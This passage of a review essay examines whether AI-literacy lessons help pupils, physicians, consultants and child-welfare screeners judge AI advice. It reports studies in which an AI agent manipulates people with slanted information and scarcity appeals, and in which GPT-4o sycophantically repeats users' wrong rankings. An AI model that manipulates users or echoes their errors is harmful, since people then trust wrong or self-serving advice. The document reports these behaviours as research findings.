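| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils accepted weak prompts less often, but it is less clear whether they got better at telling weak prompts from good ones. Discrimination, the measure of this ability, was 0.53 for them and 0.28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

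The rise in follow-up questions is the clearer result. A pupil can ask another question after a poor answer without having recognised the weak prompt in advance. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils' scores didn't drop when they did this, perhaps because they had practised writing replacements. The Estonian text gave pupils reasons to reject an answer, but the workshop also taught them what to do next.

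The school timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed in ability or in how their teachers had prepared them. The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between pupils in the same class, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, more than a fifth of those who attended. If these pupils were weaker or less interested, their absence could explain the small gain in scores. It could hardly explain the difference in follow-up questions, because even if all 27 had asked them at the rate of untrained pupils, the workshop group's rate would still have been about 51%.

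Accepting a prompt is also different from accepting an answer. The closest measure of reliance on the AI was whether pupils judged its answers correct. The workshop pupils' judgements depended more than the other group's on whether the prompt was good, which suggests they were better at noticing poor answers. But the researchers analysed these judgements only where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt, so the two groups were judging different sets of answers.

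### Short lessons for adults

Some short lessons seem to have worked better than the Estonian one. Puppart and Aru describe a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among students. They suggest that earlier findings may not carry over to chatbots because people may trust a simulated AI differently. They also cite work by Chiang and Yin in which a short text on how an AI gets worse with unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. In a 2022 experiment, Chiang and Yin gave lay people tutorials on machine learning. An interactive tutorial about the particular model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but not among weaker participants.

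Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a game called LLMimic, in which people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained. Players predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, then pick whichever of two answers would earn the higher reward. A score on the screen rises or falls with each choice, and some examples show how a model can flatter, stereotype or manipulate.

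In the experiment, 141 American adults played the game and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then chatted with an AI agent that tried to persuade them either to donate to a children's charity, to hand over money for no particular cause, or to book a "featured" hotel. The payments were simulated, and participants knew it.

People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If the agent would otherwise have persuaded half of them, it would persuade about 37% instead. The estimate is imprecise, and the true share in that example could be anywhere from 26% to 49%.

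Persuasion fell for the charity as well as the malicious request, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build general resistance to both good and bad causes. They see some signs of better judgement, because players who paid gave more to the charity than other donors (an average of $72 versus $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43 versus $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the paper reports no significance test for the differences.

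Players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful. This rating is weak evidence that they judged well, because the agent relied heavily on slanted information and appeals to scarcity.

### Teaching people not to lead the AI

Some errors depend on what the user types. Chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. If an AI repeats its user's mistakes, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

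Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether better prompts could reduce the problem. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for surviving an imagined emergency. In each task, they made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did two tasks before a lesson and two after it.

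All 60 participants watched a video on AI literacy that covered sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask the AI for criticism and request evidence.

People who started with a poorer ranking got poorer advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes. Compared with the general group, the special lesson cut the odds that GPT-4o would put a user's wrong item in exactly the same position by about three quarters. But GPT-4o still included the wrong items as often as before, and people's final rankings were no better.

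Part of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, since on a related measure the AI had copied the specially trained group more than the other group before the lesson. Because both groups saw the first video, the experiment can't show whether learning about sycophancy in general helped.

These results suggest that prompting lessons have limits. Once a user has introduced a wrong idea, asking the AI for criticism may change how it presents the idea without removing it. A user could instead ask for the AI's ranking before giving their own, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

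### Notices that AI makes mistakes

The most common general lesson is a one-sentence warning on the screen. In a randomised trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. One group also saw a prominent notice saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

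Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The title overstates the evidence, because the data are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Most students ignored the advice anyway, so there was little reliance for a notice to reduce. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial measured how readily students take advice, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

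Other evidence on notices is mixed. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with false answers from chatbots and found that general warnings had the weakest and least consistent effects. In one of these studies, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates, and tested a permanent disclaimer and two other changes to the display.

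Puppart and Aru report that the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues' account is less favourable. They report that each change reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not make people better at relying on the right answers. In another study in the review, Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

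In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, users gave low marks to vague notices such as "AI can make mistakes" but responded well to direct advice to double-check an answer or verify the results. Repetition may be part of the problem. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that the same standard disclaimer often appears with many types of response, so users can't learn anything from it about a particular one.

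### Can a general warning improve discrimination?

A general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so if it only makes people warier, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same. In the worked example at the start, such wariness cut correct decisions from 74 to 62 in 100. The loss is larger when there are more than two possible answers, because a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. The Estonian pupils managed this only about a third of the time.

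A warning can do better if it leads people to check. Suppose the user in that example, who accepts 90% of the answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time, checks half of the answers, and every check reveals whether the AI is right. The user now accepts 95% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, and makes 87 correct decisions in 100. All of the improvement comes from the checks, so a user who reads the same warning but cannot check can only become warier.

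This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. Participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments could see which cell colour was more common, and a general warning reduced their errors, though not consistently. Chiang and Yin's tutorial helped people who were good at the task. The Estonian pupils could rarely work out the right answer, and the text made them reject more good advice. The French pupils could ask follow-up questions to get more information.

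But perfect checks are rare, and most checks take time. The spacecraft operators who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis show that even a thorough check can fail. The explanation also rests on comparisons between studies with different tasks and AIs. To test it directly, researchers would give the same warning to people who can check an answer and people who can't.

Such a test would also have to record each of the steps that Blanchard and colleagues distinguish: doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. They found that nearly all studies measure the last step, but far fewer directly measure doubting or checking. If a study records only the last step and finds that a warning has no effect, researchers can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

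Blanchard and colleagues consider warnings about specific weaknesses more promising than general ones. They rely partly on the experiment with woodpeckers, reviews and satellite photos, but there too the warnings helped mainly on a task that people could already do on their own.

### What changes behaviour

The lessons differ in length, in whether people practised, and in what the researchers measured afterwards.

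| Study | Lesson | Practice during the lesson | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 4-minute text | None | Rejected more right answers |
| Morrill and Noetel | 5-minute text | None | Less over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Fan and colleagues | 15-minute game | Choosing a model's outputs | Harder to persuade, whatever the cause |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Videos on prompting | None | AI copied errors less literally, but final answers no better |
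| Clerc and colleagues | 2-hour workshop | Judging answers and revising prompts | More follow-up questions, fewer weak prompts accepted |

The longest lesson had the clearest effect on what people did, but it also included the most practice, so these studies can't show whether length or practice made the difference. Practice seems the more likely cause, because the French pupils improved at almost exactly what they had practised. The test also measured the action the lesson taught, and researchers are more likely to find an effect there than on a final result that depends on many other skills. The workshop pupils' scores rose by only about one point in 20. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could compare two lessons of equal length, one with exercises and one without.

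Self-reports are a poor substitute for any of these measures. The Estonian pupils who read the full text rated themselves better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but made slightly worse choices about its answers. Among the French pupils, ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes towards AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.01). LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51 to 55 out of 70, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade.

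High ratings may partly reflect confidence. Fernandes and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance on the law-school problems less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's press release that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence", but the study shows only that the two are correlated. Confident people may rate both their AI literacy and their performance more highly. A school that judged its AI course by asking pupils how much they had learned could therefore mistake increased confidence for increased skill.

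In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) taught 109 Greek 16-year-olds for about eight hours, including tasks in which they tried to make ChatGPT-5 give false answers. Many of the pupils interviewed afterwards said they now used AI only in subjects they already knew, where they could check its answers.

Their rule follows from the need to check the AI's answers, and it is more selective than general wariness because it depends on what the user knows. But a pupil who is good at history and weak at chemistry would use the AI for history, where it can help least, and go without it in chemistry, where even an imperfect assistant might be right far more often than the pupil. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether pupils followed the rule.

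## Trials with physicians and consultants

Knowing the subject helps professionals catch an AI's errors, and should make them better at it than pupils, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, respectively.

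Hospitals and firms therefore have reason to train their staff, and many now do. Very few trials can show whether such training works.

### Two trials in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues ran two randomised trials in which all the physicians had already taken a course on using language models.

The earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to GPT-4o helped physicians with written cases. Half of the 58 physicians could consult GPT-4o as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only the usual resources. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases. For each case they listed likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps they would take. Graders scored these answers against a rubric.

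Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 27.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The two groups took about the same time. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

The physicians still did better than the AI in 31% of cases. According to LUMS, Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. These cases sound like an error region, and physicians who could recognise them in advance might do better than the AI alone. The trial didn't test whether physicians could be taught to recognise them.

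The later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician worked on six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

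*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered recommendation suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
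|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the second column came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the error-free group. The effect was probably larger among those who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

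But not all of this gap is harm. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored the recommendation still lost the help that the error-free group got on the same case. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate lost help from harm.

Another experiment that Bihorac describes did include a baseline of clinicians working without AI. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss.

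### Everyone took the course

Many readers take the wrong-advice trial as proof that training fails. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, writes that AI literacy training made no difference to automation bias. The newsletter AI-Rx concludes that this is not an education problem. It also attributes the drop in scores to using AI at all, although the higher-scoring group had ChatGPT too.

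In *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), both groups of physicians took the course and had ChatGPT-4o. The groups differed only in whether the advice contained errors, so the trial measured how much wrong advice reduced trained physicians' performance. It can't show whether the course limited that loss. Physicians without the course might have lost twice as much, or the same amount.

The earlier trial has the same limitation. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required every participant to have had at least ten hours of training, and the groups differed only in access to GPT-4o. Yet the trial's abstract concludes that the result underscores a critical need for AI education. That may be true, but the trial can't show it because it included no untrained physicians.

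The table below shows how little one can infer from the observed scores. The top row gives rounded results from the wrong-advice trial, and the other rows give invented scores for untrained physicians, each consistent with those results.

| Physicians | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (observed) | 85 | 73 | 12 |
| Untrained, if the course halved the loss | 85 | 61 | 24 |
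| Untrained, if the course did nothing | 85 | 73 | 12 |
| Untrained, if the course only made physicians warier | 93 | 73 | 20 |

In the last row, untrained physicians follow the AI more readily. They score 93 on cases with good advice and 53 on cases with planted errors, which averages 73. Trained physicians score 85 and 61, which also averages 73. The course cuts the loss from flawed advice from 20 points (93 to 73) to 12 (85 to 73), but physicians who get flawed advice score no better on average, and those who get error-free advice score worse.

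### A trial that would measure the course

Researchers would need to recruit physicians who have not taken the course and randomly assign them to take it before or after the test. In the test, every physician would judge some cases with right advice and some with wrong advice, and the researchers would report the results for each separately. If the course taught physicians to tell right advice from wrong, those who took it before the test would do better than the others on cases with wrong advice and no worse on cases with right advice.

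Testing the physicians on a few cases without AI would show whether the course had also improved their own diagnoses, since 20 hours of working through medical examples might do that. A third group could take a 20-hour course in diagnostic reasoning that doesn't mention AI. If they caught as many of the AI's errors as the physicians who took the AI course, the lessons about language models would have added nothing.

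Such a trial would have to be much larger. In the wrong-advice trial's sample-size calculation, 25 physicians per group were enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Testing whether a course halves a 14-point loss, with four separate groups (trained and untrained, each with error-free or flawed advice), would mean detecting a 7-point difference between two differences. That takes about 65 physicians per group, or 260 in all. Giving every physician both kinds of advice would reduce the number. But if 130 physicians took the course, the teaching alone would use 2,600 hours of their time, which may be one reason nobody seems to have run this trial.

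### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias. They argue that wrong information from any source can mislead a physician, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that physicians defer to machines in particular. A direct test would give physicians the same wrong advice attributed to different sources.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to each of 265 physicians, 138 of them radiologists and 127 in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

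Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but they were misled just as often. In the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

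More recent studies mostly found the same. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* is an exception. In this later study with the same X-ray materials, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Because the advice was correct, the higher accuracy may mean that the label made physicians more willing to follow it. If the label had the same effect on wrong advice, an AI's mistakes would do somewhat more harm than a colleague's.

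The objection therefore seems largely right about the cause. The result is still worrying, since a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis has over-relied on the AI whatever the reason. But the cause affects what a course should teach. If any confident suggestion can anchor a physician, teaching how language models predict the next word may address the wrong problem. Practice in testing suggestions against the findings might help more, such as asking whether ALS would explain the drooping eyelids and those antibodies.

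Some errors call for lessons specific to AI. Language models sometimes invent evidence, such as a muscle test to support a diagnosis of ALS, which a human colleague would rarely do. A physician who has learned this can check that every result the AI cites is in the patient's record, which takes little time and no special expertise.

### American physicians without the course

A similar trial in the United States seems to provide the missing untrained group. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 but received no training beforehand, and 29 of the 50 had never used such tools or had used them less than once a month. Scores were only 2 points higher with GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 6.

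| | United States, no course | Pakistan, after a course |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Model alone | 92% | about 83% |

The course may explain why the American physicians gained 2 points and the Pakistani physicians more than 27, though the American scores are medians and the Pakistani ones are averages. The Americans could have gained much more, since GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than physicians working without it. They gained about a tenth of that difference, while the Pakistani physicians gained about 70% of the corresponding difference in their trial.

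But the two groups differed in much more than training. Physicians who score 43% on their own have less confidence in their own diagnosis to give up when they adopt the AI's, and people who already have an answer tend to stick to it. The Pakistani physicians also had more time and a newer model, and had been willing to spend at least ten hours learning to use the model. Any of these could account for part of the difference in results. Within the American trial, physicians who used language models more than monthly gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed.

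Even if the course caused the whole difference, the result would only show that trained physicians make more use of good advice, which would be a valuable reduction in under-reliance. A physician who accepted everything GPT-4o suggested would also have done very well in the Pakistani trial, so the comparison doesn't measure how well physicians catch errors.

### Help at the moment of decision

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a way to help trained physicians during the task. They gave 72 of these physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely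 to be, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could be between 1 and 14 points. The trial can't show which cue helped, because everyone in the cue group saw both the general accuracy figure and the rating for each case. The rating is the more likely cause, since only the rating separates good recommendations from bad ones.

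The planted errors may have made the rating look better than it would be in a hospital. The researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's text, so the other models had not made the same mistakes and could detect them. Models trained on similar data may share some natural errors, and a shared error could get a green light. Every participant had again taken a course, so this trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would use the cues equally well.

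Courses could also teach physicians to make their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. Bihorac describes two relevant experiments. In one, by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 American physicians scored 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, 48 physicians listened to recordings of heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

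Showing the AI that first opinion may influence its answer. In an analysis of 58 exchanges from the Stanford and Microsoft experiment, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, compared with 3% if it had not. This may be the same sycophancy that the lesson on prompting did not fix, so a course should probably advise physicians to write down their own diagnosis but keep it out of the prompt. No trial here tested doing both.

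### Physicians who see what happens to the patient

Physicians might learn about an AI's errors through clinical work, without a course, if they find out how each patient fares. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians and an imaginary disease. An AI labelled each of 60 patients as highly or poorly sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

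The labels were meaningless, since patients of both types recovered 70% of the time with the drug and 20% of the time without it. Physicians generally trusted the labels anyway, gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and struggled to learn from the results that the drug worked equally well for everyone. They rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for any patient, and the physicians did not realise that either.

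Physicians' own treatment decisions can make uninformative labels of patients' sensitivity to a treatment look right. Suppose 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recover, whatever their label. If a physician treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 15 of the 30 labelled poorly sensitive, on average 18 of the first group and 13.5 of the second will recover, as the AI seemed to predict. The physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group to see that they recovered at the same rate.

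The feedback was instant and accurate, far better than most physicians get. Training for physicians may therefore need to cover how to interpret outcomes as well as how AI fails. However, the experiment gave the physicians no other information about the patients, and in a real clinic they might notice signs that contradict a label.

### A lecture and a practice case for students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a short exercise with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again.

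Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who started with the poorest rankings benefited most. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could evidently tell that it had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change had helped.

All the students heard the lecture, so this exercise also has no untrained group. Comparing the two rankings measures the effect of the chatbot. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the case with a teacher-led discussion, which could show the 26 students where the AI had misled them. The school could test this by giving a second case afterwards and comparing these students with others who had no discussion.

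Students who can diagnose a case unaided have a better chance of spotting an AI's wrong suggestion. Bihorac describes a trial with fourth-year medical students in China in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after AI access ended, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had no AI. The analysis included only 389 of the 496 students who entered the trial and used a single case. The trial didn't test whether the better diagnosticians were better at rejecting an AI's mistakes.

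### Consultants and a prompting overview

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) did compare trained and untrained users of the same AI in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave about half of them a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. These consultants advised a company's chief executive on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer, but a careful reader could find the reason in the interviews.

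One group worked without AI and another used GPT-4. A third group used GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts for it.

| Group | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70% |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% |

The consultants who got the overview did 10 points worse than those who only had access to the AI. With roughly 125 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points, so the overview may have done no harm. But it is unlikely to have helped by more than about 2 points.

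In its account of the experiment, Boston Consulting Group says the overview covered GPT-4's limitations as well as prompting, and suggests that training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the model. Alternatively, better prompts may have produced more persuasive versions of the wrong answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

All the consultants in this part of the experiment had the same task, on which GPT-4 tended to mislead them, so someone who rejected every AI answer would have seemed to have ideal judgment about when to trust it. On a separate set of tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. An overview that encourages people to use AI could therefore benefit a firm if most of its work is of that kind. To teach consultants to recognize which kind of task they are facing,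 a course would need to give them practice with examples of both.

Newer models would probably handle the brand task much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. A firm repeating the experiment would need a task on which current models still mislead people, and such tasks are becoming harder to find.

### Measuring error detection at work

It is hard to find randomised trials that train employees to use current AI and then measure how many of its errors they catch. Employers can measure use and speed from software logs, but to measure error detection they need work whose errors are already known.

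Before training, clinicians may detect few of an AI's errors. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and the group did no better when the stakes were higher. If a course doubled the detection rate, clinicians would still miss more than two thirds of the false statements.

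A fairly small trial could detect an effect that large. If employees caught or missed each error independently of the others, about 110 planted errors in each group would give a good chance of revealing a rise from 16% to 32% in the share caught. That would take 11 employees per group if each reviewed ten documents with one error in each. Because some people are consistently better at spotting errors than others, the employer would need several times that many, but a few dozen per group might be enough.

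The employer would choose at random who takes the course first, and test everyone before the second group starts. The documents should contain many correct statements, so that the researchers can tell whether people have become better at detecting errors or just more wary in general.

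## Interviews, surveys and deployed tools

There are few randomised trials, so most evidence from daily work comes from watching people use a tool and asking them about it. These studies show what people were taught, what they worked out for themselves and what they still wanted to know.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists who were being introduced to an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know about the system as a whole, including its known strengths and limits, its tendencies, and the goal its developers had designed it to meet.

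A system's design goal affects how a pathologist should interpret its answers. If developers tune it to miss as few cancers as possible, it will raise more false alarms, so its "no cancer" usually deserves more trust than its "cancer". A new user can learn this from one sentence, without a list of error regions.

The interviews can't show whether these facts would improve diagnoses, and neither can the traffic-light experiment, because everyone in it got a card with similar facts.

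### A risk score with little instruction

Since 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports that a child may be mistreated. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that the child will later be removed from home. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, the supervisor needs a formal override to close the case without an investigation.

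For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The training these workers remembered covered how to run the tool and view its score. Few recalled being told which factors the tool used or how it weighted them, and the screen showed only a number or a message that an investigation was mandatory.

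The county withheld these details because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who understood the tool would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Yet the county had published documentation online, so the public could read more about the tool than the workers learned in training.

The workers improvised by betting on what the score would be before running the tool and talking over surprising results with colleagues at nearby desks. Some ran a case twice, once without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records affected the score.

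Guessing a score and then seeing it gives quick, clear feedback, but only about what the tool will say. A screener could become very good at predicting scores without learning which ones were wrong. Even as a way to learn how the tool worked, the method had mixed results:

| What many or some workers believed | How the tool worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
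| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report means a higher score | True for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowers it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The tool stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The current allegation makes little or no difference | The tool has counted the broad type of allegation since 2018 |

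One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Some workers concluded that the tool was unreliable, and one compared using it to religious faith.

The secrecy may not have prevented gaming either. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score and described holding back when entering the type, to avoid raising the score unfairly.

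### Facts the tool doesn't have

The workers' one good guide to the tool's mistakes was their knowledge of facts missing from its data. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller described a visiting relative whose presence was worrying, and the tool had no data on the visit. Workers also discounted high scores that seemed to come from parents in a custody dispute repeatedly reporting each other.

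In an earlier quantitative analysis of the same hotline, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers could generally detect and override erroneous scores. Kawakami and colleagues' observations suggest that they did so by checking scores against information the tool lacked.

A trainer could teach this by listing the information a tool can't access and giving a few cases where a missing fact changes the answer. This lesson doesn't require statistics on the tool's errors, and it stays true after an update unless the developer adds new data. It also suits chatbots, which usually have no information about a client or patient beyond what the user types.

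The workers wanted to know which factors and which relatives had raised a score, which databases the tool drew on, and whether dead relatives counted. Several wanted to remove a factor and see how the score changed. Five of the 13 believed that understanding the tool better would help them judge when to trust it, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

It is also hard to tell when a score is wrong. The tool predicts outcomes over two years, while screeners mostly ask whether the child is safe now. A high score for a teenager reported for skipping school may be an accurate forecast but a poor reason to investigate. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts. The agency also learns less about families it doesn't investigate, which is another case of selective labels.

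### Pressure to agree

Some workers followed scores they thought were wrong. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode mandatory investigations, and they believed they had sometimes crossed an unspoken limit. One supervisor described helping screeners with cases that had low-risk allegations but high scores because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

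Overriding a score also took extra work because the worker had to write an explanation. The tool's designers meant this to encourage reflection and collect feedback, but workers said they rarely got a useful reply. Some felt the replies only explained why the score was right, and stopped sending comments. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

Teaching workers when to doubt the tool would have little effect on those who recognise a bad score and accept it anyway. A study that counted only final decisions would classify this as over-reliance and might recommend a better tutorial, even though the employer needs to change how it treats overrides.

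The evidence comes from 13 people in one office, and their accounts didn't always match their behaviour. One screener said the tool had never changed any of their recommendations, but the researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score that was below the mandatory level.

Workers, by contrast, generally ignored scores in the middle of the range, because nothing on the screen explained what a 12 meant. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) also reports that decision makers disregarded these scores, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Training could at least explain how, if at all, such a score should affect a decision.

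### Practice for new screeners

*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how the same research group then involved hotline workers in designing training materials, so that the workers could help decide what the lessons should teach and how to measure success.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's help, at a faster pace than real work allows and with nothing at stake. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations showed that they had used the written case narratives, which the AI couldn't see, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

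Because there was no reliable answer key, the researchers proposed a different goal for training, called critical use, which means weighing a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. Practice seems able to quickly teach novices something that hotline workers took years to learn.

Novices who learn to decide like experienced workers don't necessarily make better decisions, though. Cheng and Chouldechova studied a real child abuse hotline in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* and found that senior workers were far more likely to send a report for investigation, even after accounting for the tool's score. Senior workers may be better at recognising danger, or they may have become more cautious, and a novice who learns to decide as they do will pick up the habit either way. The novices also practised without a manager counting their overrides, so they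 might act differently in a real office.

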